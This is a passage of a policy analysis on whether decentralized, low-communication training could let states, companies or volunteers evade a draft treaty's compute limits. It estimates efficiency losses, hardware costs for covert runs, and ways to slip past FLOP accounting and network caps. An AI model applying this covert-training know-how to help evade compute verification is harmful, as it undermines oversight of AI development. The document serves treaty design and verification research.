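Companies often over-train deliberately because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Epoch AI reports that recent open models have used up to 480 tokens per parameter. Rahman therefore considers χ too harsh a measure for moderate over-training. The developer of a covert model might also want it to run cheaply on a few chips. But χ is the relevant measure for a treaty concerned with the most capable model someone could build.

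Over-training also requires a lot of text. The largest runs Rahman considers would use tens of trillions of different tokens, more than developers have so far collected from the open web. A developer who ran out would have to repeat text, which teaches the model less each time. Rahman's estimates don't account for this loss.

### Rahman's efficiency model

Rahman combines these losses in a simulator that estimates how good a model a split run could produce. It starts with the FLOP that the chips actually perform and multiplies them by a series of penalties, each between 0 and 1:

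η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

local-equivalent compute = FLOP performed × η

quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × χ

Quality-adjusted compute is the amount of well-allocated, single-site computation that would give a model of equal quality. The penalties are:

| Penalty | Cause | Typical value |
|---|---|---|
| η_H | Replicas drift apart between exchanges | 0.90–0.98 |
| η_comp | Compression distorts the updates | 0.99 |
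| η_rep | Averaging many replicas wastes progress | 0.15–0.90 |
| η_act | Sites that share one replica compress the activations they exchange | 1 if each site holds a whole replica, 0.56 in a cautious estimate for eight stages |
| χ | The model is too small for the computation | 0.21–0.98 |

Drift between replicas reduces efficiency to η_H = 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps between exchanges and α shrinks as models grow. For a model with 250 billion parameters, α is about 0.05, so exchanging every 50 steps wastes about 9 percent of the computation. The number of replicas usually affects efficiency much more.

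Suppose a run performs 10²⁵ FLOP with η_H = 0.91, η_comp = 0.99, η_rep = 0.5 and χ = 0.54, and each site holds a whole replica:

local-equivalent compute = 10²⁵ × 0.91 × 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁴

quality-adjusted compute = 4.5 × 10²⁴ × 0.54 ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴

The draft treaty counts the FLOP performed, so this run would be illegal, at ten times the limit. The resulting model would be only as good as one trained efficiently at a single site with 2.4 times the limit, and a verifier would need that lower figure to judge how dangerous a hidden run might be.

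#### How far to trust the estimates

Rahman fitted the penalties to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas. The simulated runs use models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many replicas. Rahman says these extrapolations mostly underestimate what an evader could achieve. The model does penalize additional replicas more heavily than Epoch AI's. One simulated run on about 600 sites has an η of 0.15, while at Epoch AI's rate η would fall that low only with more than 10,000 sites.

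The evidence published since May is mixed. SPlus and the improved averaging rule suggest that a skilled developer could lose less efficiency than Rahman assumes. But Rahman's results seem to depend too heavily on how often replicas exchange updates. In the simulator, 16 replicas that exchange every 2 steps are slightly more efficient than 2 replicas that exchange every 18 steps when training the same 91-billion-parameter model. Belilovsky and colleagues found that extra replicas do harm even when they exchange after every step, at least in small models trained with AdamW.

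Multiplying the penalties also treats them as independent, but compression does more harm when replicas exchange updates less often. Rahman's test against Covenant-72B supports the assumptions about compression for a large model, but that run never had more than about 20 replicas. The estimates for sites that share a replica are even less certain. Quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls to about half of Rahman's best guess if the cautious value for activation compression is used.

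Rahman concludes that split runs could cross existing and proposed thresholds, including the draft treaty's, but that the exact figures are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. This seems fair, because a run at the draft treaty's limit needs few replicas. The ten undeclared clusters in the earlier example would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days, and researchers have repeatedly tested training with that many replicas. Even if splitting wasted a third of the computation, the clusters would need only about 110 days to match a model trained at one site with 10²⁴ FLOP.

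### A few huge sites or many tiny ones

A developer with enough money can avoid almost all of these losses by using a few very large sites with extremely fast connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a design with 23 data centers in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 50,000 times the draft treaty's limit, in about 100 days.

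The sites would exchange full gradients at every step, as in ordinary data parallelism, so the run would take longer but the model would be no worse. Epoch AI imagines a model with 72 trillion parameters and a gradient of about 1.1 petabits (1.1 million gigabits). Sending the gradient over links of 6 petabits per second would take about 0.19 seconds, and the signal would need another 0.024 seconds to travel around 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Each step takes 4.8 seconds of calculation, so the exchanges would lengthen the run by at most 5 percent, or five days.

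Each link would be 60 million times as fast as a 100-megabit consumer line, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 percent of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers, excluding chips. The design depends on a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, a size Epoch AI extrapolated from smaller runs. If such a large batch worked badly, the steps would have to be shorter and the exchanges would take up a larger share of the time.

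A single site would also lose some efficiency at this scale. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that the time needed to move data within and between chips starts to reduce utilization when a three-month run exceeds about 10²⁸ FLOP. Dividing the chips into a few groups can save time when hardware fails, as it did in Google's simulations of Decoupled DiLoCo.

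None of this helps a developer hide, because the smallest of the 23 sites would have about 110,000 chips and draw 300 megawatts, and crews would have to lay fiber between the sites along major highways. Tiny sites on ordinary internet lines are much harder to detect, but they have to rely on compression and infrequent exchanges, which reduce efficiency. Epoch AI notes that spreading a run over more than 1,000 sites would require different methods and offer little advantage, except perhaps concealment.

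## Could hardware outside declared sites reach the treaty's limits?

In simulation, about $1.6 million of hardware outside declared sites could complete a training run above the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Rahman used the simulator described in the previous section to search for the least expensive hardware that could complete a run of a given size in up to about two years, with every site below 16 H100-equivalents. The sites had 100-megabit-per-second consumer internet connections with a delay of a tenth of a second. Passing the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP took about $31 million of hardware, and passing California's threshold of 10²⁶ took about $3.8 billion.

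Splitting a run does not exempt it from the European and Californian laws, so the last two figures give only the cost of training without a conspicuous building.

### How the cost rises

Rahman also simulated runs as large as those that trained four well-known models. In the table, local-equivalent compute accounts for the losses from splitting the run, and quality-adjusted compute also accounts for over-training. The last column is the hardware cost divided by the quality-adjusted compute.

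| Target | Hardware cost | Local-equivalent FLOP | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Cost per 10²⁴ quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's limit | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $6.3 million | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.9 million |
| EU threshold | $31 million | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $4.8 million |
| GPT-4 | $91 million | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | $12 million |
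| Llama 3.1 405B | $441 million | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $37 million |
| GPT-5 | $2.3 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | $120 million |
| Californian threshold | $3.8 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $180 million |

A run at the Californian threshold costs about 124 times as much as one at the EU threshold but provides only 3.3 times the quality-adjusted compute. Both kinds of waste grow with the size of the run. Rahman notes that costs would rise much less steeply if the sites could be larger. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents therefore does little to prevent a run at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it makes very large covert runs extremely expensive.

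The costs in the table cover only chips, servers and networking, not electricity, premises, staff or failed attempts. But a developer could exceed the draft treaty's limit with less hardware than the table suggests, because the treaty counts every operation the chips perform, including wasted ones. The simulated run at the EU threshold performs about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total and would pass 10²⁵ after roughly nine months.

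At that threshold, splitting the run costs about three times as much as training at one site. Rahman says no company would accept such an increase today, but a company facing a ban might.

### Would the result be a frontier model?

The figures in Rahman's paper don't support its conclusion that split training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". The largest simulated run is worth 2.1 × 10²⁵ well-used FLOP, about the same as the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That is about a third of the paper's figure for GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵. The largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, or 24 times as much as the simulated run.

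The comparison with GPT-4 understates how capable the model would be, though, because quality-adjusted compute doesn't account for how good the training algorithms are. With 2026 methods, a developer would get a much better model from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP than OpenAI could when it trained GPT-4.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The same day, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay on how companies could measure and slow progress at the frontier. Kaplan argues that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability, and that a developer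 might stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Rahman's largest simulated run is within a factor of five of that figure, so the claim about frontier models may be closer to the truth than the paper's own evidence could show. But it isn't established, partly because "most" may leave out the strongest models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The commenter Vladimir Nesov replied that Claude Fable, one of the company's best models, may well have taken more compute. Nesov guessed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first version of Fable 5, or 10²⁶ with efficiency gains that arrived later in the year. Even the lower estimate is five times the figure for the largest simulated run.

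Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough estimate. That possible error is larger than the 24-fold gap to Grok 4.

A covert developer would also need algorithms as good as Anthropic's. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a developer using published methods would presumably need more compute for the same result. The compute used in a model's final run also excludes the work of finding out how to train it. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A covert team would have to run its own experiments or obtain the results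 of someone else's. Obtaining those results would let it build a much stronger model with the same undeclared hardware.

The disclosure therefore matters for a treaty even though the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is far below California's threshold of 10²⁶. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that governments regulate large developers' models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI has identified 33 public models that probably reached that level.

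#### The shortage of text

The simulated run at 10²⁶ FLOP would also need far more text than the tens of trillions of tokens that Rahman mentions. After adding back the computation lost to splitting, the run performs 2.54 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a model with 180 billion parameters, so by the 6ND rule it processes:

2.54 × 10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 180 × 10⁹) ≈ 235 trillion tokens

That is 16 times as much text as DeepSeek-V3 trained on. The developer would have to repeat text many times or generate most of it artificially, so the estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is probably too high. The run at 10²⁵ FLOP is much more plausible in this respect because it would need about 28 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as DeepSeek-V3 used.

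### Why could a run last two years?

The simulated costs depend heavily on the two-year limit, because a developer with half the time needs at least twice the hardware. Rahman takes the limit from a formula in Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

T is the length, in years, of the longest worthwhile run. The three terms in the denominator are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar (g_H), software efficiency (g_S) and spending on training (g_I).

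The formula describes a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can choose when to buy chips and start. Waiting allows the developer to use better chips, better algorithms and a larger budget, but leaves less time for training. If these advantages together grow at rate g, the useful computation from a run that starts at time s and ends at deadline d is proportional to:

e^(g × s) × (d − s)

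This is largest when d − s = 1/g. Until then, delaying the start by a day gains more from better hardware than it loses in training time. A run that starts earlier will be overtaken by a competitor's shorter run that starts later.

The growth rates have to be natural logarithms of the yearly multiples. Rahman's figures for today are 1.37 times a year for hardware, 3 times for software and 3.5 times for spending:

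g = ln 1.37 + ln 3 + ln 3.5 = 0.315 + 1.099 + 1.253 = 2.667

T = 1 ÷ 2.667 = 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months

Under a treaty, Rahman assumes growth of 6 percent a year for hardware, 50 percent for software and 3 percent for spending:

g = ln 1.06 + ln 1.5 + ln 1.03 = 0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030 = 0.493

T = 1 ÷ 0.493 = 2.03 years, or about 740 days

Rahman chose the slower rates after corresponding with the treaty's drafters. The draft treaty is meant to stop progress in AI hardware and algorithms, but Rahman thinks it would more realistically only slow that progress.

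#### How firm is the limit?

The right limit on run length under today's conditions is open to dispute. Epoch AI puts it at about nine months, twice Rahman's figure, because it leaves out the growth of spending. A developer whose budget grows can buy more chips during the run, so it has less reason to delay starting until it has more money. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a fuller calculation of this case to their original report, and with their older growth rates the limit rose from 6.5 months to 10.2. In the slowed-down world, spending grows so little that leaving it out lengthens the limit only from 740 days to about 790.

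Algorithmic progress matters much more. If a treaty slowed hardware and spending as Rahman assumes but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the longest worthwhile run would last about ten months. If algorithms stopped improving entirely, it would last more than 11 years. A more effective ban on research would therefore let an evader usefully spend more time on one run. In practice, worn-out chips or the growing chance of discovery would end such a long run much sooner.

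According to Epoch AI, the training time of the leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach only nine months around 2027. The formula also applies only to a developer racing others, since someone content with a particular level of capability could train for longer than T.

Rahman acknowledges that an evader might prefer to finish quickly, but says the simulated hardware would exceed the thresholds "by wide margins" even in six months. That isn't true of the cheapest options. The $1.6 million run performs about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 740 days, so in six months it would perform about 4 × 10²³, less than half the treaty's limit. Passing the limit in that time would take about two and a half times the hardware, which would cost about $4 million. That is still a small sum for a company or a state, so Rahman's conclusion about 10²⁴ FLOP holds even if the two-year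 run is unrealistic.

### How much could volunteers assemble?

The hardware in Rahman's scenarios belongs to one well-funded developer. Volunteers could also pool machines they already own. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

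The first trend doesn't seem to have held since then. The largest decentralized runs of 2025 used at most about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Another 20-fold increase would have brought the record to around 10²⁵ FLOP by now, but Covenant-72B, apparently the largest finished run to date, used 4.8 × 10²³. However, one year is a short time to judge a trend driven by a handful of projects, and a larger run may be under way.

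The largest active network Epoch AI found was Templar, which Covenant AI used to train Covenant-72B. Epoch AI put Templar's effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data center. At that speed, Templar would reach the draft treaty's limit in 13 days. But dividing Covenant-72B's total training compute by its three months of training gives an average of only about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At the lower speed, Templar would be nearly 5,000 times slower than the data center and would need about six months to reach the limit. The lower figure is the better guide to what volunteers have achieved, because it comes from a finished model.

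To judge how large a network might become, Epoch AI looked at two existing projects. One, Folding@home, uses computer time donated by volunteers to simulate proteins, and reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A network that fast would pass the draft treaty's limit in five days and could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. However, Folding@home's machines work on separate simulations and don't have to exchange updates as training replicas do. If training on 10,000 sites needed six times the usual computation, as Epoch AI roughly estimated, the 100-day run would be equivalent to only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at a single site.

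The other project is Bitcoin, whose participants have built infrastructure worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site drawing about a gigawatt, which could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's specialized chips can't train models, so this comparison shows only how much hardware people will buy when a network pays them for it.

From these two cases, Epoch AI concluded that the largest networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computation. It thought this left room for three to six more years of growth at the current pace. At a growth rate of 20-fold a year, however, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Epoch AI still considers it unlikely that decentralized developers will match the frontier this decade, mainly because it doesn't expect them to gather enough chips.

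The world has plenty of AI chips, about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 by Epoch AI's count, and the largest data center held less than 2 percent of them. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued through 2026, the world now has roughly 50 million. But most of these chips belong to companies with better uses for them, and the treaty would require nearly all of them to be in declared sites.

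### States, companies and volunteers

The three kinds of developer would face different obstacles:

| | State | Company | Volunteer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Billions from secret budgets | Billions, but investors and auditors expect to know where large sums go | Donated machines, or payment in digital tokens |
| Chips | Can buy abroad or divert domestic stock | Has many, mostly in sites that it would have to declare | Potentially many, but often with little memory |
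| Data | Can collect text or demand it from companies | Already has large, carefully selected collections | Mostly public text |
| Staff | Can assign experts and punish leaks | Employs the best experts, who can resign and talk | Open to anyone, including informants |
| Time | Can wait years | Needs revenue from the model | Depends on participants' continued interest |

Leading companies could easily afford the smaller runs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, $31 million is about seven hours' spending and $3.8 billion about five weeks'. Profiting from a banned model would be harder, since a company couldn't openly sell it or explain to customers how it had become so capable.

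States could obtain the chips for even the largest simulated run, which would need about 75,000 H100-equivalents. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that China has received about 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022, against 72 percent for the United States. If China has a tenth of some 50 million H100-equivalents, the run would take about 1.5 percent of its stock. Countries with few AI chips would have to acquire them abroad, and smugglers have already moved comparable quantities. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth reached China through Malaysia. The chips for the run would cost less than that, because about half of Rahman's $3.8 billion total is for servers and networking. However, those smugglers were evading export controls, and a treaty would also put inspectors at the destination.

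China has fewer chips than the United States, which limits what it can do openly but wouldn't prevent a covert run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of China's largest, at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Even so, a state that fell behind in an open race might see more to gain from cheating under a treaty that held everyone else to 10²⁴ FLOP.

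Maintenance would be a serious burden for a very large covert run, even for a state. Rahman cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, in which 16,384 chips had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, 75,000 chips would have a failure every 40 minutes and about 27,000 over two years. The run could continue without the failed chips, but people would still have to replace them at thousands of separate sites. The $1.6 million run would have a failure about once every two months, and a few people could maintain it.

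In a volunteer training run, each participant would maintain their own machines, but the run would depend on public recruitment and on participants staying for months. Volunteers could probably pass 10²⁴ FLOP if the authorities allowed it, since Covenant-72B came almost halfway. A ban would discourage most of them from taking part, while a state or company could continue with a few people it trusted.

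## Are reinforcement learning and fine-tuning easier to spread out?

A developer who starts from a published model can skip pre-training, the phase that the cost estimates above assume. Much of the remaining work, post-training, is easier to spread among sites. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation goes into generating text, which each machine can do without contacting the others. In fine-tuning, a developer can leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of added ones, so the sites have little to send each other.

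### How reinforcement learning works

Reinforcement learning on a language model repeats three stages. The model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch. A program then scores every attempt, for example by comparing the final answer with the correct one or by running code against tests. Finally, the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

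Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, call Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) the dominant algorithm for models that reason at length before answering. It compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

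A machine that generates attempts needs the problems and a recent copy of the model, and it sends back only text and scores. It doesn't need the gradients and optimizer states that take up much of the memory in training. Generation also takes a large share of the chips' time. Epoch AI explains that memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate text, so generating an attempt takes more chip-hours than calculating the gradients from it.

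### Learning from a slightly outdated model

The simplest arrangement alternates between generating and training, so every machine has to wait for the new parameters before it can generate again. Asynchronous training removes the wait by letting machines keep generating with an older version of the model, typically two to five steps behind, while the new one is in transit.

The older model's attempts differ a little from what the current model would write. A long enough delay harms learning, but short delays seem harmless. Before the *INTELLECT-2* run, Prime Intellect trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters at several delays, and with delays of up to four steps its scores rose as they did with no delay. The company argues that delay does less damage in reinforcement learning than in pre-training because a slightly outdated model can still find correct solutions, which are still worth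 learning from.

### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2 in May 2025. Training started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and used 285,000 problems, about 90% in mathematics and the rest in programming. By Epoch AI's count, more than 800 contributed machines generated attempted solutions. Prime Intellect updated the parameters entirely on a cluster it controlled, so only the generation was spread out.

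In each round, the contributors made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, and the central cluster took eight training steps on the results. Sending the new 62-gigabyte model to the contributors took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. The contributors sent back far less data. Even if every attempt had been 10,000 tokens long, the text of a whole round would have totaled about 160 megabytes.

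A full batch of checked attempts was ready 22 to 29 minutes after the new model arrived, and the cluster needed 21 or 22 minutes to train on each batch. The attempts came from a model at least two rounds old, so these stages could overlap and the training chips were rarely idle. Prime Intellect also had to check that strangers had used the right model. Its software compared a fingerprint of each machine's internal calculations with one from its own calculations. This check took as little as a hundredth of the time needed to generate the text.

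The contributors performed 4 to 4.5 times as many FLOP as the central cluster. This was partly deliberate, because the software discarded problems on which all attempts scored the same and kept generating until it had a full batch. Prime Intellect expects the ratio to rise as models work on harder problems, where most attempts fail.

The model itself improved only slightly:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
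|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025) attributes the small gains to the base model, QwQ-32B, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. QwQ-32B was also less stable in training than a related model without that history, and the company suspects that each further round of reinforcement learning makes a model harder to train. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that hundreds of scattered machines can do the generating, but weak evidence that the result will be a much stronger model.

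When the INTELLECT-2 run began, Clark (2025) saw it as a challenge to AI policy. Much of that policy assumes that only a few organizations can gather enough computing power to train powerful systems, and Clark thought successes like this one could enable loose federations to do so by pooling their chips. INTELLECT-2 only partly fits that description, because it depended on one company's cluster and on a base model that another company had paid to pre-train.

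### Sending only what changed

The 14-minute broadcast now looks avoidable. Miahi and Belilovsky found that, because of rounding, about 99 percent of a model's parameters look the same after a step of reinforcement learning. Training software keeps a precise 32-bit copy of each parameter but calculates with a 16-bit version, which changes only if the parameter moves by roughly 1/256 of its value. A parameter of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008. At the learning rates common in reinforcement learning, one step moves it by about 0.000003, so it would take about 26 steps in the same direction to change the 16-bit version used to generate text.

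The trainer can therefore send only the parameters whose 16-bit version changed, and the receiver reconstructs the model exactly. For a model with seven billion parameters, this reduced each transfer from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes. If the machines received an update every 50 seconds, keeping them busy 90 percent of the time would require a connection of 0.2 gigabits per second, compared with 20 gigabits per second for sending the whole model. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar hundredfold reduction, also without losing information. A reduction of that size would cut INTELLECT-2's broadcast from 14 minutes to about 8 seconds.

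The central cluster is harder to split up because trainers at different sites have to combine their updates, as in pre-training. Miahi and Belilovsky believe they were the first to show that DiLoCo's approach works for reinforcement learning on language models. Each trainer took several steps alone, then sent only the changes large enough to affect the 16-bit model and saved the rest for later. On mathematics problems, four models learned as well as with ordinary DiLoCo. In the largest test, each message shrank from 30.5 to 1.8 gigabytes. Keeping the trainers busy 90 percent of the time would still take 2.6 gigabits per second of bandwidth, 13 times as much as the generating machines need. The method has not been tried on a model close to the size of the leading ones.

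### Training a small set of added weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the data in another way. The developer freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to each of the model's matrices. If W is a matrix with d rows and d columns, the adapted version is:

W_new = W + B × A

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, where r, called the rank, is small. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, W has 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 131,072, or 128 times fewer. Every site already has W, so the sites exchange only A and B or their gradients. Each site also needs much less memory, because the frozen parameters require no gradients or optimizer state.

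But a low rank restricts what the model can learn, and *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) points out that even these small updates strain a single trainer's connection when many machines download them. It proposes training at a high rank and sending a low-rank version.

LoRA greatly reduces the data that machines must send each other, but it saves far less computation. Each token still passes through the whole model, and the gradients still travel back through its layers. The only work saved is calculating gradients for the frozen parameters, which is about a third of the total in the 6ND rule. A limit on FLOP therefore restricts LoRA almost as tightly as ordinary fine-tuning, if the authorities know about the run.

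### How much can post-training add to an open model?

The draft treaty sets a lower limit for post-training, 10²³ FLOP. Whether that is low enough depends on how much capability that amount of computation can add to the open models already in circulation.

The coding company Cursor offers the clearest public example of heavy post-training on someone else's model. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Digital Applied (2026) reports that post-training the earlier Composer 1.5 took more computation than pre-training its base model. It also cites an outside estimate that Cursor's own work made up about 85 percent of the total computation for Composer 2.5.

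If that estimate is right, Cursor used between five and six times as much computation as Moonshot. Even if Kimi K2.5 took only as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, Cursor's share would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 170 times the draft's post-training limit, so the limit would have ruled out this kind of project. Pre-training still matters to Cursor, which in May was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation.

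Frontier companies disclose less about their own training. Kourabi and Patel (2026), two industry analysts, wrote in January that the major gains of the preceding months had come from spending more computation on reinforcement learning, though they credited part of the improvement to better pre-training. Epoch AI warns that there is little public data on how reinforcement learning scales. Even the 85 percent figure for Composer 2.5 doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because Cursor also continued pre-training the model on a large collection of code. Reinforcement learning has clearly become a major use of computation, but nobody outside the companies can confidently estimate its share of the computation used to train a typical frontier model.

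Epoch AI also thinks reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. If so, a fixed limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow larger improvements each year, just as the limit on new models would.

### Do generated attempts count?

A FLOP limit means little for reinforcement learning until the parties agree whether to count the compute used to generate the model's attempts at a task. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. That wording favors counting the attempts, since training cannot work without them. But a machine that only generates attempts changes no parameters, and the treaty generally permits running existing models. Neither the definitions nor the article on training limits settles the question.

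A run like INTELLECT-2 might need approval only if generation counts toward the threshold. If its attempts averaged 10,000 tokens and Prime Intellect's two weeks of experiments had been one continuous run of 22-minute rounds, then by the 6ND rule the central cluster would have performed about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP and the contributors about 3 × 10²² generating the attempts. If only the cluster's work counted, the run would fall below the draft's Monitored Threshold and need no approval. Counting generation as well would bring the total to about four times that threshold, though still less than half of the post-training limit.

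European law is clearer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer deciding whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP must include the computation that generated its training data, unless the data are publicly accessible. This includes discarded data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. The developer must also count the computation used to produce any existing parameters it builds on, so a model made from an open one starts with its predecessor's total. Computation for tests that don't improve the model is exempt.

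The Commission's approach to generation would suit the treaty better than leaving the matter open. Counting only the updates would ignore four-fifths of the computation in a run like INTELLECT-2, and a developer could improve the model further by generating more attempts and keeping only the most useful. But counting generation would make inspections harder, because inspectors would have to distinguish text generated for training from text generated for customers. The chips run much the same computation in both cases, and a developer may decide to train on the output only after generating it.

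Counting generation would also change how long a run takes to reach the limit. Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 5 to 20 percent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent in pre-training. At the reinforcement learning rates and 16-bit precision, the largest cluster that may go undeclared would need one to four years to perform 10²³ FLOP, rather than the 73 days implied by the drafters' more optimistic assumptions. But many sites can share the generation with almost no loss, so this slowness protects the treaty less than it seems to. A verifier who watched only the machines that update the parameters would also miss most of the computation.

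## Can network limits keep declared chips from training?

Inspectors can know where chips are without knowing what they are being used for. The draft treaty generally allows declared sites to run existing models for users, and the same hardware could train a new model. Inspectors could look at the operator's code and data, but companies and governments would be reluctant to show those to a rival. Some researchers therefore propose limiting the network between groups of chips, so that each group could still answer users' requests but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. This only works if training needs far more communication than serving users does, so low-communication training is a threat at declared sites too.

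### From fixed sets to network caps

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 under the name "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a preset group of chips, or pod. Each chip can connect at high speed only to others in its pod, connections to the outside are very slow, and the chips disable themselves if they detect tampering. Chips in large clusters often break, so the operator needs a secure way to replace them.

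O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity and connects only to authorized chips. A regulator can raise or lower the number of chips it may connect to. They warn that better decentralized training could undermine both versions by making slow connections between pods sufficient for training.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adapts the idea to chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart propose networking equipment with a physical switch that gives each pod either a normal connection of about 400 gigabits per second or a slow one of about 1 megabit per second. Inspectors and security cameras would check the switch, and nobody outside the company would need to see its models or data. A government could easily reverse the restriction. That might make governments more willing to accept it, but it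 offers little protection if one leaves the treaty.

To choose a cap, Scher and Thiergart considered pods of 128 H100s, the number Meta used to hold each copy of its 405-billion-parameter Llama model during training. In ordinary training, each pod would have to send 131 gigabytes per second. Serving users would take at most 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less. They then assumed that a cheating developer could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which would lower the rate needed for training to 13.1 megabytes per second. A cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second would still make training about 100 times slower.

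So far, allowing for a 10,000-fold reduction has been generous. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them 73-fold, so they sent about 2,200 times less data than in ordinary training.

The cap would also hinder legitimate work. Loading the Llama model into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take 75 days, so the operator would occasionally need a faster connection. Inspectors would then have to confirm that this connection carried only an approved model.

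### How wide is the gap?

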